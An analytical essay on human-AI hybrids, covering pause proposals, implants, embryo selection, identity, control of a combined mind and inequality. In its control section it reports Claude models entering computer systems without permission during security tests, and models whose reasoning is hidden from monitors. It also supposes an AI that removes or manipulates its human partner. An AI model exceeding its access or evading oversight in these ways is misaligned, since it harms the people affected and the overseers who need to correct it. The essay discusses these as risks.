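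He also listed drawbacks of limiting pretraining loss. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit would encourage labs to get more out of that later stage, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's worries, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then move faster once the limit rose.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants to go further and pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate that, without any slowing, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

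None of these proposals aims to give enhanced people time to arrive. The labs' limits would rise when monitoring improves, which might take months or a few years. Keeping AI below the level Patel expects in 2030 until the embryos of 2027 have grown up and earned doctorates would require a delay of 22 years, or 12 years using Erdil's median date. Implants on the optimistic schedule would need a five-year delay using Patel's date and none using Erdil's, so a pause helps implants far more than it helps genetics.

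### Enhancing people first

Some people would accept delaying AI by decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with present methods would end up with goals nobody intended and would kill everyone. They say humanity must succeed on its first real attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to try again, and they don't believe today's researchers can do it. They want governments to halt the race to build superintelligence by treaty. In the meantime, they suggest, biotechnology could be used to make some people smarter, and those people could work out how to build a safe AI.

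Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who once worked at the same institute, surveyed the methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). They include gene editing in embryos or adults, brain emulation, dense implants that connect brain regions or whole brains to each other, and transplanted neural tissue. He favours changing the genes of future children. That route has an advantage over the others because some combinations of human genes have already produced a von Neumann, whereas nobody has seen a brain with a million artificial connections. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the uncertainty and says he made up the numbers in his summary table.

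Today's methods would produce very few such people. Even if all parents chose among ten embryos, only about one child in 4,500 would have an IQ above 160. The strategy therefore needs iterated selection or large-scale editing, neither of which works in humans yet, and the treaty would have to last while they are developed and for 25 years afterwards. A long treaty is possible, since the one against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested bombs since then, and a training run may become easier to hide than a bomb programme as algorithms improve.

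Clever people also don't necessarily work on safety. Von Neumann worked on nuclear weapons, among other things, and Hsu expected enhanced people to build better machines. A government or company that paid for their education might expect the same. If making AI safe requires experiments on powerful AI, a ban would also leave enhanced researchers with little to experiment on. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that extra intelligence would help here, since an abler researcher needs fewer experiments. But they cannot show in advance that a few more standard deviations of intelligence would be enough.

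Christiano's plan depends on fewer future developments, because it relies on people who already exist and a pause long enough for them to do the work. Enhancement makes more sense as insurance. AI progress might stall for an unforeseen reason, or a treaty might hold, and abler people would then be useful in the 2050s. They will be available by then only if someone starts work on enhancement well before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

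The conditions for arriving in time are very different for each form of hybrid:

| Form | Earliest date | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | already here | People keep adding something that improves the AI's work, even as companies replace the AI every few months. |
| Implanted | about 2035 | Trials in healthy adults follow soon after the present ones. The device improves thinking more than a screen does. AI still needs a partner in the mid-2030s. |
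| Enhanced by embryo selection | about 2052 | Selection becomes much stronger than choosing among ten embryos, which would also push the date back. AI stalls, or governments hold it below the best experts for decades. |
| Enhanced by editing | about 2080 | Geneticists find the causal variants and can safely change hundreds at once. AI stalls, or a ban lasts for about half a century. |
| Uploaded | no credible date | Scientists can turn a scan of a particular brain into a working mind before anyone builds an equally able AI without copying a person. |

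## Who would be in control of a combined mind

The fifth premise of the argument for hybrids is that a hybrid, if it arrives in time, will keep human values and stay under human control. Some supporters go further and see merging with AI as the way to make AI safe. The two best known, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, also have a commercial interest in the idea through Neuralink and Merge Labs. Merge Labs was valued at $850 million before it fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*.

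### The case for merging

Musk fears that AI will make people irrelevant. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider quotes his remedy, "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". The forum post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* reports his view that people already have a digital extension of themselves and could merge with AI by improving the link between that extension and the cortex. Musk gave the blogger Tim Urban a fuller description in 2017, which niplav quotes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021). The AI would be a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. "It’s not some thing that you offload to, it’s you", Musk said. Urban added that if the AI disagreed with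 you about a plan, it would feel like an argument with yourself.

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman worried more about conflict. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, and that nobody can prevent superhuman AI from arriving. People could either merge with it or serve as its "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and wanted a single team whose members all care about one another. He counted both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging.

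Writers with no company to promote have made similar arguments. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. On the EA Forum, Strad, a recent graduate working in technology, suggests that if an AI were part of us, its motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if engineers had programmed them in.

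Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A separate superhuman AI would compete with people and win.
2. People can join with AI so closely that the two become one mind.
3. An AI that is part of a person shares that person's aims.
4. A mind with one person's aims is safe for everybody else.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support. Strad admits that it rests on intuition. Altman's single team, whose members all care about one another, would certainly be safe, but AI safety researchers are already trying to create such a team, and he doesn't explain how a merger would produce one. Hudson (2017) pointed out at the time that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring us with them.

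Something can be part of a person without sharing their aims, as a tumour or a craving is. Altman argued that the merge had already started because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He had himself become "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made an effort to resist. If that was an early merger, the aims that prevailed were the ones companies had given their algorithms.

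The argument may also be circular. A comment under niplav's post quotes Carl Shulman, who points out that merging safely requires an AI that already has acceptable aims. Anyone who had such an AI wouldn't need the merger for safety, and could ask the AI to arrange one later if people still wanted to merge.

### Whether the result is still the person

The second premise raises the question of whether the original person still exists, which comes before the question of control because a person who no longer exists can't control anything. Suppose Ruth, a chemist, has an implant that connects her brain to an AI. At first the AI supplies 10 percent of the steps in her thinking, mostly looking up compounds and checking sums. Some years later it supplies 90 percent, including the design of her experiments, and eventually 99.9 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit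 for steps of thought.

Ruth could reach each stage in two ways. The AI could add to what her brain does or take over work her brain used to do.

| AI's share | Total thinking if the AI only adds | Work left to her brain if the AI replaces | AI steps for each of hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as much as before | 90% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 10 times | 10% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 0.1% | 999 |

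The extended mind thesis gives the most favorable account of a person's situation in a combined mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, in which players decide whether a falling shape fits a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to see whether the shape fits. If an implant rotated the shape, most people would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to describe the button differently merely because it is outside the skull.

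Clark and Chalmers' main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, and that the notebook is therefore part of his mind. It is always at hand, easy to use and automatically trusted, as the thesis requires, and Otto also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

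At 10 percent, Ruth's AI is as available and trusted as the notebook, but it also produces ideas she has never considered, let alone accepted. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that earlier acceptance is necessary. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this kind of case "midtended" because the result lies between what a person intended and what a process outside the person produced.

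Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that Otto, who relies on a notebook, and Inga, who relies on her memory, aren't really alike. Human memory reconstructs the past each time and checks the result as it goes, while a notebook only stores writing. This objection has less force against an AI, which also reconstructs its answers. But the AI checks them against standards that come from its training rather than from Ruth.

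The thesis faces a bigger difficulty at 99.9 percent. In the museum story, Otto already wants to see the exhibition, and his notebook supplies only the address. If Ruth's AI also suggests where to go and why she would enjoy it, it does more than the notebook did. On this view, her brain and the AI would still form one system, but the thesis gives no reason to call that system Ruth rather than an AI with a small biological attachment.

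Schneider thinks Ruth may not survive at all. In *The Future of the Mind*, a talk published by Edge, she imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, then another for the internet, and keeps going, and asks at what point they stop being the same person. Her answer in the Financial Times, as reported by The Next Web (2019), was that "there will be a point at which you end your life". Whether she is right depends on what a person is, and her Nautilus essay describes the main options.

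If Ruth is essentially her brain, she survives as long as enough of it does, so adding to her brain is safe but replacing it would eventually kill her. If she is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, as Kurzweil believes, she could survive on any hardware that preserves the pattern. If there is no such thing as a self, she has no self to lose. Schneider also warns that AI may not be capable of consciousness. If it isn't, replacing the parts of the brain that produce consciousness would leave something that behaves like Ruth but experiences nothing.

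Schneider argues against the pattern view with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but he climbs out of the scanner with the tumour still in his head, while a healthy android believes that it is Jake. Both have his pattern, but they can't both be him. A patternist could also require a continuous path through space and time, which would make the man with the tumour the real Jake. This saves the theory, but it means that a hybrid could not survive by uploading a copy of its mind.

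Ruth never gets into a scanner, though. Her changes are gradual, and Kurzweil would reply to Schneider that everyone changes gradually. He compares a person to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, and writes that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. This is an exaggeration, because a neuron's DNA usually lasts as long as the neuron. More importantly, a replacement molecule does the same job as the old one, while an AI upgrade is supposed to do something new. Going slowly may let Ruth notice a loss and turn back, but many small changes can still add up to a complete one.

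In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons replacing his cells a few at a time until the person on the table was just like Greta Garbo. Nobody could identify the cell whose replacement ended his existence, and he concluded that in the middle of the range, the question of whether the person is still Parfit has no real answer. He thought people should worry instead about how many of their memories, intentions and character traits carry over, which is a matter of degree.

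On this view, Ruth should ask how much of herself each upgrade keeps. If each keeps 90 percent, she has about 48 percent of what she started with after seven upgrades, about 10 percent after 22, and about 1 percent after 44, which would take 22 years at two upgrades a year. Each Ruth is closely connected to the next, so there is never a moment of death, but the last shares almost nothing with the first. Parfit would point out that something similar can happen over an ordinary long life.

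His view is comforting about survival, but it creates a problem for consent. Ruth signs the contract for her first implant at 40. If the person living with the implant at 62 has only 1 percent of the character Ruth had when she signed, it is hard to see why the contract should bind that person.

On the adding route, none of these losses needs to happen. Ruth's brain and memories stay intact, and she could in principle have the device switched off. But while it is on, she does only one-thousandth of the combined mind's thinking, and surviving as a small part of that mind doesn't put her in charge of it.

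### Whose aims direct the whole

Linking a person to an AI lets them exchange information, but it doesn't give them the same goals. Similarly, the hotline set up in 1963 let Washington and Moscow exchange messages much faster, which made misunderstandings less likely, but it didn't make either government want what the other wanted. niplav applies this reasoning to implants. A person with a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and correct it, and an implant lets that person do the same things faster. If it doubles the speed at which people supervise AI, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as fast.

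The human brain is a better comparison for supporters than the hotline. A thick bundle of fibres joins its two halves, and after surgeons cut the bundle to treat severe epilepsy, some patients found one hand undoing what the other had just done. So a fast link can help two thinking systems act as one. But the halves of a brain grow up together in one body, with the same pains and rewards, whereas Ruth's AI was trained before it was linked to her, on other people's text and a company's idea of good behaviour.

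Musk's comparison with the limbic system has a similar problem. The cortex coexists with the limbic system partly because the cortex is smarter. niplav points out that the new layer would be smarter than both and might have different goals.

Engineers could use the link to train the AI on Ruth's aims. In one design that niplav considers, the AI shows her possible outcomes, reads from her brain how much she likes each one, and looks for ways to bring about her favourites. This is the most promising form of the idea, because her values would enter the system. However, the training rewards whatever produces a strong signal of approval. If the device can also write to her brain, the easiest way to get that signal is to stimulate her brain directly.

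Another design leaves all long-term planning to the person and gives the AI only short-term tasks. Ruth would then have real authority, but she would slow the system down, which would give competing companies a reason to remove people like her.

niplav also argues that an AI with aims of its own would have a reason to remove its human part, since Ruth could interfere with whatever it was trying to achieve. The conclusion depends on an assumption that niplav states openly, that the AI tries to maximise some goal. Today's models don't clearly do that, but they have caused harm in pursuit of much smaller goals. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported. The testers had deliberately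 switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which means finding arguments for what one was going to do anyway.

Motivated reasoning would be especially hard to catch in an implanted hybrid. When Ruth reads a bad argument on a screen, she can notice that somebody else is making it. If Urban is right about how a merger would feel, she would experience the same argument as her own second thoughts.

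### A human part that only approves

Even an honest AI would leave Ruth with too much to check. If she spent all her steps checking, and each of the AI's steps took one of hers to check, she could check all of its work when it did 10 percent of the steps, a ninth when it did 90 percent, and a thousandth when it did 99.9 percent. If a harmful plan at that last stage contained 100 steps that would reveal it, checking a thousandth of the AI's steps at random would find at least one of them about 10 percent of the time.

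A person can direct work without checking every step. Chief executives set goals, read summaries and judge results, and some run companies of 100,000 people. But they also have auditors, rivals and unhappy employees who tell them when a summary is wrong. If one AI does all of Ruth's research and also writes the summary, she has no second source. She could use a separate AI as an auditor, which would help as long as the two didn't share the same faults. Her position would then be much like that of anyone supervising AI from a desk, and the implant would add little.

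People also tend to check less than they could. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that AI output is so fluent and plausible that users may accept it without evaluating its accuracy. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised experiment in which students with ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students with a human expert, but monitored and directed their own thinking much less. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness". The same article cites studies in which AI improved people's thinking when they questioned its answers and compared alternatives, so the habit isn't inevitable. But this kind of checking takes time, which the human, as the slower partner, lacks.

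An AI's past good behaviour cannot fully replace checking it. Lindsey (2026), who leads Anthropic's work on understanding the inside of its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning to spot trouble see less of the thinking.

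Other evidence is more encouraging. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, compares what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection with what a typical human would want. The author considers the choice close and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

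Those were faults that researchers already knew how to measure. A direct connection to a human brain would be a new situation for any model, and no test exists for how a model would behave in it. Ruth's AI might be reliable as a laboratory assistant and still do something unexpected when it first receives her fear or boredom as input.

### Manipulation, intruders and the company

Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto, who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street and so walks to the wrong street. Anyone who got hold of the notebook could change the address and send him wherever they liked. Clark and Chalmers conclude that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

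An implant makes manipulation easier to carry out and harder to notice. niplav observes that people have had a long time to evolve defences against manipulation through speech, but no time to evolve them against manipulation through their neurons. A device that only reads the brain avoids the worst of this, although an AI could still use it to learn how the user's mind works and then manipulate them through ordinary words. Such a device also gives up much of what supporters hope for, because it can't send finished ideas back into the brain.

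Intruders are a realistic worry because older implants have been vulnerable to them. In 2017 the FDA announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers after researchers showed that someone nearby could send them commands. Nobody is known to have used the flaw to hurt a patient. Erler and Müller raise the same possibility for brain-computer interfaces, where an attacker could harm the user or make the user harm others. A doctor can tell when a pacemaker is working badly because it does only one thing, but an attacker who slightly changed Ruth's opinion of a colleague would leave no such sign.

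The company that runs the AI could influence the user without breaking into the system. Erler and Müller describe an adviser that its maker has programmed to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. Schneider, in *AI and the Future of the Mind*, warns that companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder, and that dictators would have the ultimate device for mind control. She also thinks AI companies shouldn't decide the shape of the mind, which she calls a cultural and individual decision in *The Future of the Mind* (2019).

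Ruth's dependence on the company grows with the AI's share of her mind. At 10 percent, she can cancel the service and become a slightly slower chemist. At 90 percent on the replacing route, cancelling would resemble a severe brain injury, so she has to accept whatever terms the company offers. Companies now replace their models about twice a year, and at 90 percent a new model would change most of what Ruth thinks with, on a date the company chose.

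The company supplying the AI may also disappear. Second Sight sold a retinal implant to more than 350 blind people, then ran into financial trouble around 2020 and stopped supporting it. Some users whose implants failed could not get them repaired and lost the limited artificial sight they had provided. A person who relied on an AI for 90 percent of their reasoning would lose far more if its supplier went bankrupt.

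Responsibility becomes unclear even when the device works correctly. Suppose Ruth is angry with her manager and, for half a second, thinks of a resignation letter. The device reads the impulse, and the AI writes and sends the letter. The command came from her brain, but she never decided to resign. Erler and Müller ask whether people are fully responsible for commands that begin as automatic thoughts, over which they have little or no control.

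By a reasonable test, Ruth is morally responsible for the letter if she had a real chance to stop it and understood enough to know why she might. She meets that test if she read and confirmed the letter, but not if the device sent it at once, and arguably not if it was one of 500 actions she approved that hour. In the last two cases, she would instead be responsible for having let the device act so freely, and the people who designed it to do so would also be responsible. The law could still hold someone liable without fault.

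### When the human part is the danger

Everything so far concerns aims that come from the AI or its maker. If the third premise is true after all, and the AI adopts Ruth's aims completely, then the fourth premise matters, because the combined mind is only as safe as she is.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the general argument, in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and later in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that making everyone cleverer is dangerous until people also become morally better. They reason that it is easier to harm than to help. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will get a chance to save as many. Enhancement would speed up science, which increases the damage one person can do, and it takes only a few malicious people to cause a catastrophe.

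Even a low average risk per person can add up to a high total risk. Suppose 10,000 people can build a weapon that could kill millions, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using one in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent a year. If enhancement raises the number of capable people to 100,000 and changes nothing else, the chance rises to about 63 percent.

John Harris, a philosopher at Manchester, replied that moral improvement comes largely from reasoning better and understanding the consequences of one's acts, and that greater intelligence should help with both. He also objected to treatments that would make wrongdoing impossible, because people deserve credit for acting well only if they could have done otherwise. Another critic, Elizabeth Fenton, pointed out that moral enhancement would itself require a lot of new science and clever scientists to do it.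 Greater intellect could also help people develop vaccines and detectors that make weapons less deadly.

Harris is probably right that more intelligent people behave better on average, since they commit fewer violent crimes. But Persson and Savulescu's argument is about the exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists among its members. Fenton's reply is harder to answer, and it suggests doing defensive and moral research first rather than giving up enhancement permanently.

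Persson and Savulescu later imagined a remedy that is itself a kind of hybrid, a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's brain and intervenes only when somebody is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. The would-be murderer changes his mind and never knows why. People remain free in everything else. But whoever defined "terrible" would have power over the entire population, and niplav mentions an essay arguing that brain interfaces could help a totalitarian government stay in power permanently.

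A hybrid could be dangerous without being malicious. Ambitious people have usually faced limits because they need help from others, who may refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. A person whose AI supplies 99.9 percent of the thinking has the equivalent of 999 assistants, and if they share that person's aims completely, none of them will refuse. Such a person could run a business, a lobbying campaign and a hacking operation at once without having to persuade any colleagues that it was right.

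Supporters of combined minds have to choose between an AI that has some values of its own, and so refuses terrible orders, and one that has none and does whatever its owner wants. The first is much safer for everybody else, but it leaves the person without full control and so falls short of the complete union that Musk describes.

niplav worries that enhanced people might become "drunk with power", and separates intelligence from wisdom. Implants could make reckless AI developers cleverer without making them any wiser. A commenter on the post proposes connecting human brains to each other instead, with only simple AI to translate, because people already share human values on average. Each member could then object to the others' plans. But a group recruited by one government or company might not contain anyone who would.

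### A tool, a partner or a takeover

Feeling in charge is poor evidence of being in charge, since a merger that worked as Musk intends would make the AI's ideas feel like the person's own. Behaviour is a better guide, and most of the behavioural signs of who is in control apply to someone using a chatbot as well as to someone with an implant.

| Sign | Tool | Partner | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
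| Choosing goals | The person chooses them. | The AI suggests and objects, and the person decides. | The AI or its maker chooses, and the person agrees afterwards. |
| After a refusal | The work stops. | The AI gives its reasons once, then stops. | The proposal keeps coming back in new forms, or the work continues anyway. |
| A week without the AI | The person is slower. | The person is much slower but wants the same things. | The person can't say what they were trying to do. |
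| Updates | The person installs them. | The person can test, refuse or reverse them. | They arrive without notice. |
| Explaining a decision | The person can explain every step. | The person can defend the reasons under questioning. | The person repeats the AI's explanation and can't go beyond it. |

Some of these signs are easy to test. With Ruth's permission, someone independent could slip ten bad proposals that she would reject if she thought about them into the stream she approves. If she normally caught half, she would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests, so missing all ten would almost certainly mean she isn't checking.

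Changes in Ruth's aims take longer to detect. Before the operation, she could write down what she wants from the next ten years and leave copies with friends who have no implant and no connection with the company that runs her device. People's aims change anyway, and a new one may be an improvement. But her friends should worry if she can't explain a change with the device off, or if one change after another makes money for the company.

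## Who would gain and who would fall behind

The sixth premise of the argument for hybrids is that people at large can share the benefits. Doubts about this premise concern access, power and standing. Only the rich might be able to become hybrids. Hybrids, or the companies that supply them, might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Or people might stop counting as equals in morality and politics.

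| Inequality | Forms most likely to cause it | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enhanced, which needs fertility treatment, and implanted, which needs surgery | Buyers are much richer than average and stay so for decades. |
| Power | Paired and implanted, which both depend on an AI that someone else owns | Suppliers change their terms and users have to accept. Owners' share of income grows and workers' share shrinks. |
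| Standing | Enhanced and uploaded, which could differ most from other people | Laws or customs reserve offices, votes or marriages for the enhanced. |

One can occur without the others. If everyone rented the same AI from a single company, access would be equal but power would not.

### What the technology costs

Parents who want to choose an embryo by its predicted IQ first need in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A cycle costs $15,000 to $20,000 in America, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*, and only 15 states require insurers to cover it. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover IVF, according to Martschenko and Trejo's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026). IVF produced about 100,000 American babies in 2024, or 2.8 percent of births.

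Embryo screening adds to the cost of IVF. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Orchid, which predicts only health risks, charges $2,500 per embryo, and that Nucleus sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000. According to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026), Nucleus's scan alone costs about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos. Herasight charges up to $50,000.

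A commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies*, a LessWrong post, says Herasight's cheaper product, which costs about $20,000, leaves out IQ. The commenter supports embryo selection but calls this a red flag, because adding the IQ score would presumably cost the company almost nothing and the field has in effect promised to make its benefits widely available.

Very few people have used these services. According to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the companies say they have screened thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, leading to dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. Al Majalla describes the customers as typically very rich.

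Brain implants have no market price yet. Neuralink's trial participants pay nothing, as Hale (2026) explains in *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?*. Access therefore currently depends on a diagnosis rather than wealth, but that would change if the company sold implants to healthy people.

AI is far cheaper and has far more users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) lists 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists a free plan and paid plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month. The $100 plan includes Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, while customers on the $20 plan pay extra to use it. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists a plan at $500 a month.

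The $50,000 that Herasight charges for embryo selection would pay for Anthropic's $200-a-month plan for almost 21 years. But even the $100-a-month plan costs $1,200 a year, more than the average income in the world's poorest countries.

### What six points would do to a population

Choosing among five to ten embryos with Herasight's score would add roughly 6 IQ points. If one group's children gained 6 points and their scores stayed as spread out as before, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise about 3.5-fold, from 0.13 to 0.47 percent. A small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes because so few people score there.

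The number of people involved is still small. Among 200 screened babies, the expected number with an IQ above 145 rises from about 0.3 to 0.9. If parents screened all 100,000 American IVF babies born in a year, the expected number would rise from about 135 to 466. The screened children would then make up 2.8 percent of births and 9 percent of the children with an IQ above 145.

The gap could grow if families screened in every generation, but that depends on whom the children marry. A child gets half of each parent's DNA, so a parent with a 6-point genetic advantage passes on 3 points on average. Martschenko and Trejo suggest that screened people might look for screened partners, in which case each generation would start from the full gain of the previous one. If screened people always married unscreened people, the total gain would never exceed 12 points.

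| Generation | Gain if they marry each other | Share above 145 | Gain if they marry unscreened people | Share above 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.47% | 6 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 12 | 1.4% | 9 | 0.82% |
| 3 | 18 | 3.6% | 10.5 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 24 | 8.1% | 11.25 | 1.2% |

The fourth generation would be born about 90 years after the first. These gains are also overestimated, because scores become less accurate with repeated selection. A separate genetic class would therefore take most of a century to form, and it would need strict marriage habits as well as money.

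If every child gained 6 IQ points, no gap would open between them. Test publishers would reset the average to 100, and 0.13 percent of children would again score above 145. But on the old scale, about 16,600 American children a year would score above 145, instead of 4,800.

### Phones, vaccines and fertility treatment

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan expects useful enhancements to spread as other technologies have. The usual example is the mobile phone. Motorola's first handheld model cost $3,995 in 1983, and the world now has more mobile subscriptions than people. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg also expect some enhancements to be cheap, and suggest that public subsidies could help poorer people get the rest.

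AI fits this pattern well. In November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its top model by 20 percent, to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

The price of IVF hasn't fallen the way the price of mobile phones did. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, five years before Motorola's phone went on sale, and a cycle still costs as much as a car. David Sable, an investor and former fertility doctor quoted by Al Majalla, thinks the whole process could eventually cost about $15,000. That would help couples who need several cycles, but the drop would be far smaller than the one in phone prices. Some of the expense is specifically American, since a commenter on the LessWrong guide saw IVF listed at about €3,300 in the Czech city of Brno. Computing a score can become very cheap, but collecting eggs will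 still involve drugs, a doctor and a lot of discomfort.

Starting late is also a bigger disadvantage with screening than with phones. Someone who buys a phone ten years late gets the newest model and catches up quickly. But if rich families start screening in 2027 and everyone else starts in 2047, the unscreened children born in between can never use this method to catch up.

Vaccines are a better comparison in one respect, because vaccinating a child also protects the neighbours, just as a more capable researcher might help people who never paid for screening. But vaccines spread because governments and charities bought them. America licensed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1981, but most poor countries adopted it only after donors founded the vaccine alliance Gavi in 2000. Vaccination can also end once a disease is gone, whereas parents competing for advantage have no obvious stopping point.

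### Whether intelligence is a positional good

A positional good is something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. Height is partly positional because being taller than others helps a person see over a crowd, but if everybody grew ten centimetres, nobody would see any better.

Hsu has advertised embryo selection as a way to give a child an advantage over other children. Martschenko and Trejo quote him offering parents a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". MIT has a limited number of places, so each child admitted because of embryo selection takes a place that another child would have had.

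Suppose a university admits the ablest 1 percent of each year's children, and screening adds 6 points.

| Families who screen | Unscreened children admitted, per 10,000 | Screened children admitted, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 100 | 270 |
| 10% | 85 | 235 |
| 50% | 51 | 149 |
| almost all | 32 | 100 |

The first families to screen nearly triple their children's chances of admission, close to Hsu's figure. Once almost everyone screens, families who paid for it have the same odds they started with, while the few who refused have seen their children's chances fall by two-thirds. Real universities also consider money, interviews and sport, so the true effect would be smaller.

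Bostrom and Sandberg reply that most of the value of intelligence doesn't depend on having more of it than other people. Thinking clearly is worth having for its own sake, and one person's discovery can benefit millions. Buchanan compares intelligence to literacy, which helps the reader and becomes more useful as more people can read. A patient, for example, benefits from a correct diagnosis even if her doctor is no better than other doctors.

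Bostrom and Sandberg cite research on lead poisoning in which one IQ point was worth roughly 2 to 4 percent of a person's earnings. This shows that small differences matter, but it can't settle the dispute, because a more capable worker may earn more by producing more or by beating someone else to a good job.

Both sides are right about different things, since places at MIT, promotions and prestige are positional but vaccines and proofs are not. Health is the clearest case for Buchanan's side, because one person's longer life doesn't shorten anyone else's. Herasight says that choosing embryos by its longevity index gives most people one to four more years of healthy life, and Astral Codex Ten got 1.66 years when testing the index on a set of twenty embryos. But parents pay for their own child's advantage, and any benefit to strangers is a side effect.

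### Pressure to adopt

The admissions example also shows how an option can become hard to refuse. Nobody forces the last families to screen, but their children are at a growing disadvantage if they don't. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) describes the Nucleus advertisements that parents saw in the New York subway in 2025, with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". He argues that responsible parenting now involves decisions that nobody had to make before. In a survey reported by Medical Xpress (2023), people were slightly more willing to use screening if told that most others in their position did.

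Employers could apply similar pressure to adults. A law firm might never require an implant but promote whoever finishes the most work, and people with implants might finish more. For now, this pressure applies mainly to paired hybrids, since no implant makes a healthy person faster than a keyboard and screen.

Armies can put more pressure on people to accept enhancement because soldiers follow orders. In 2002 an American pilot in Afghanistan mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers, killing four. His lawyers partly blamed the amphetamines the Air Force gave pilots to keep them awake. The Air Force said the pills were voluntary, but under its consent form a commander could ground a pilot who refused them. A soldier offered an implant on those terms would have little real choice.

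Rival states might also fear falling behind, but competition between them is more likely to speed up AI, and perhaps military implants, than genetic screening. A government that paid for universal genetic screening in 2027 would get its first slightly abler researchers in about 2052, while one that bought more computers would benefit within a year. Trying to influence who has children can also be unpopular. In 1984 Singapore gave graduate mothers with three or more children priority in choosing schools, and public opposition led it to drop the scheme a year later.

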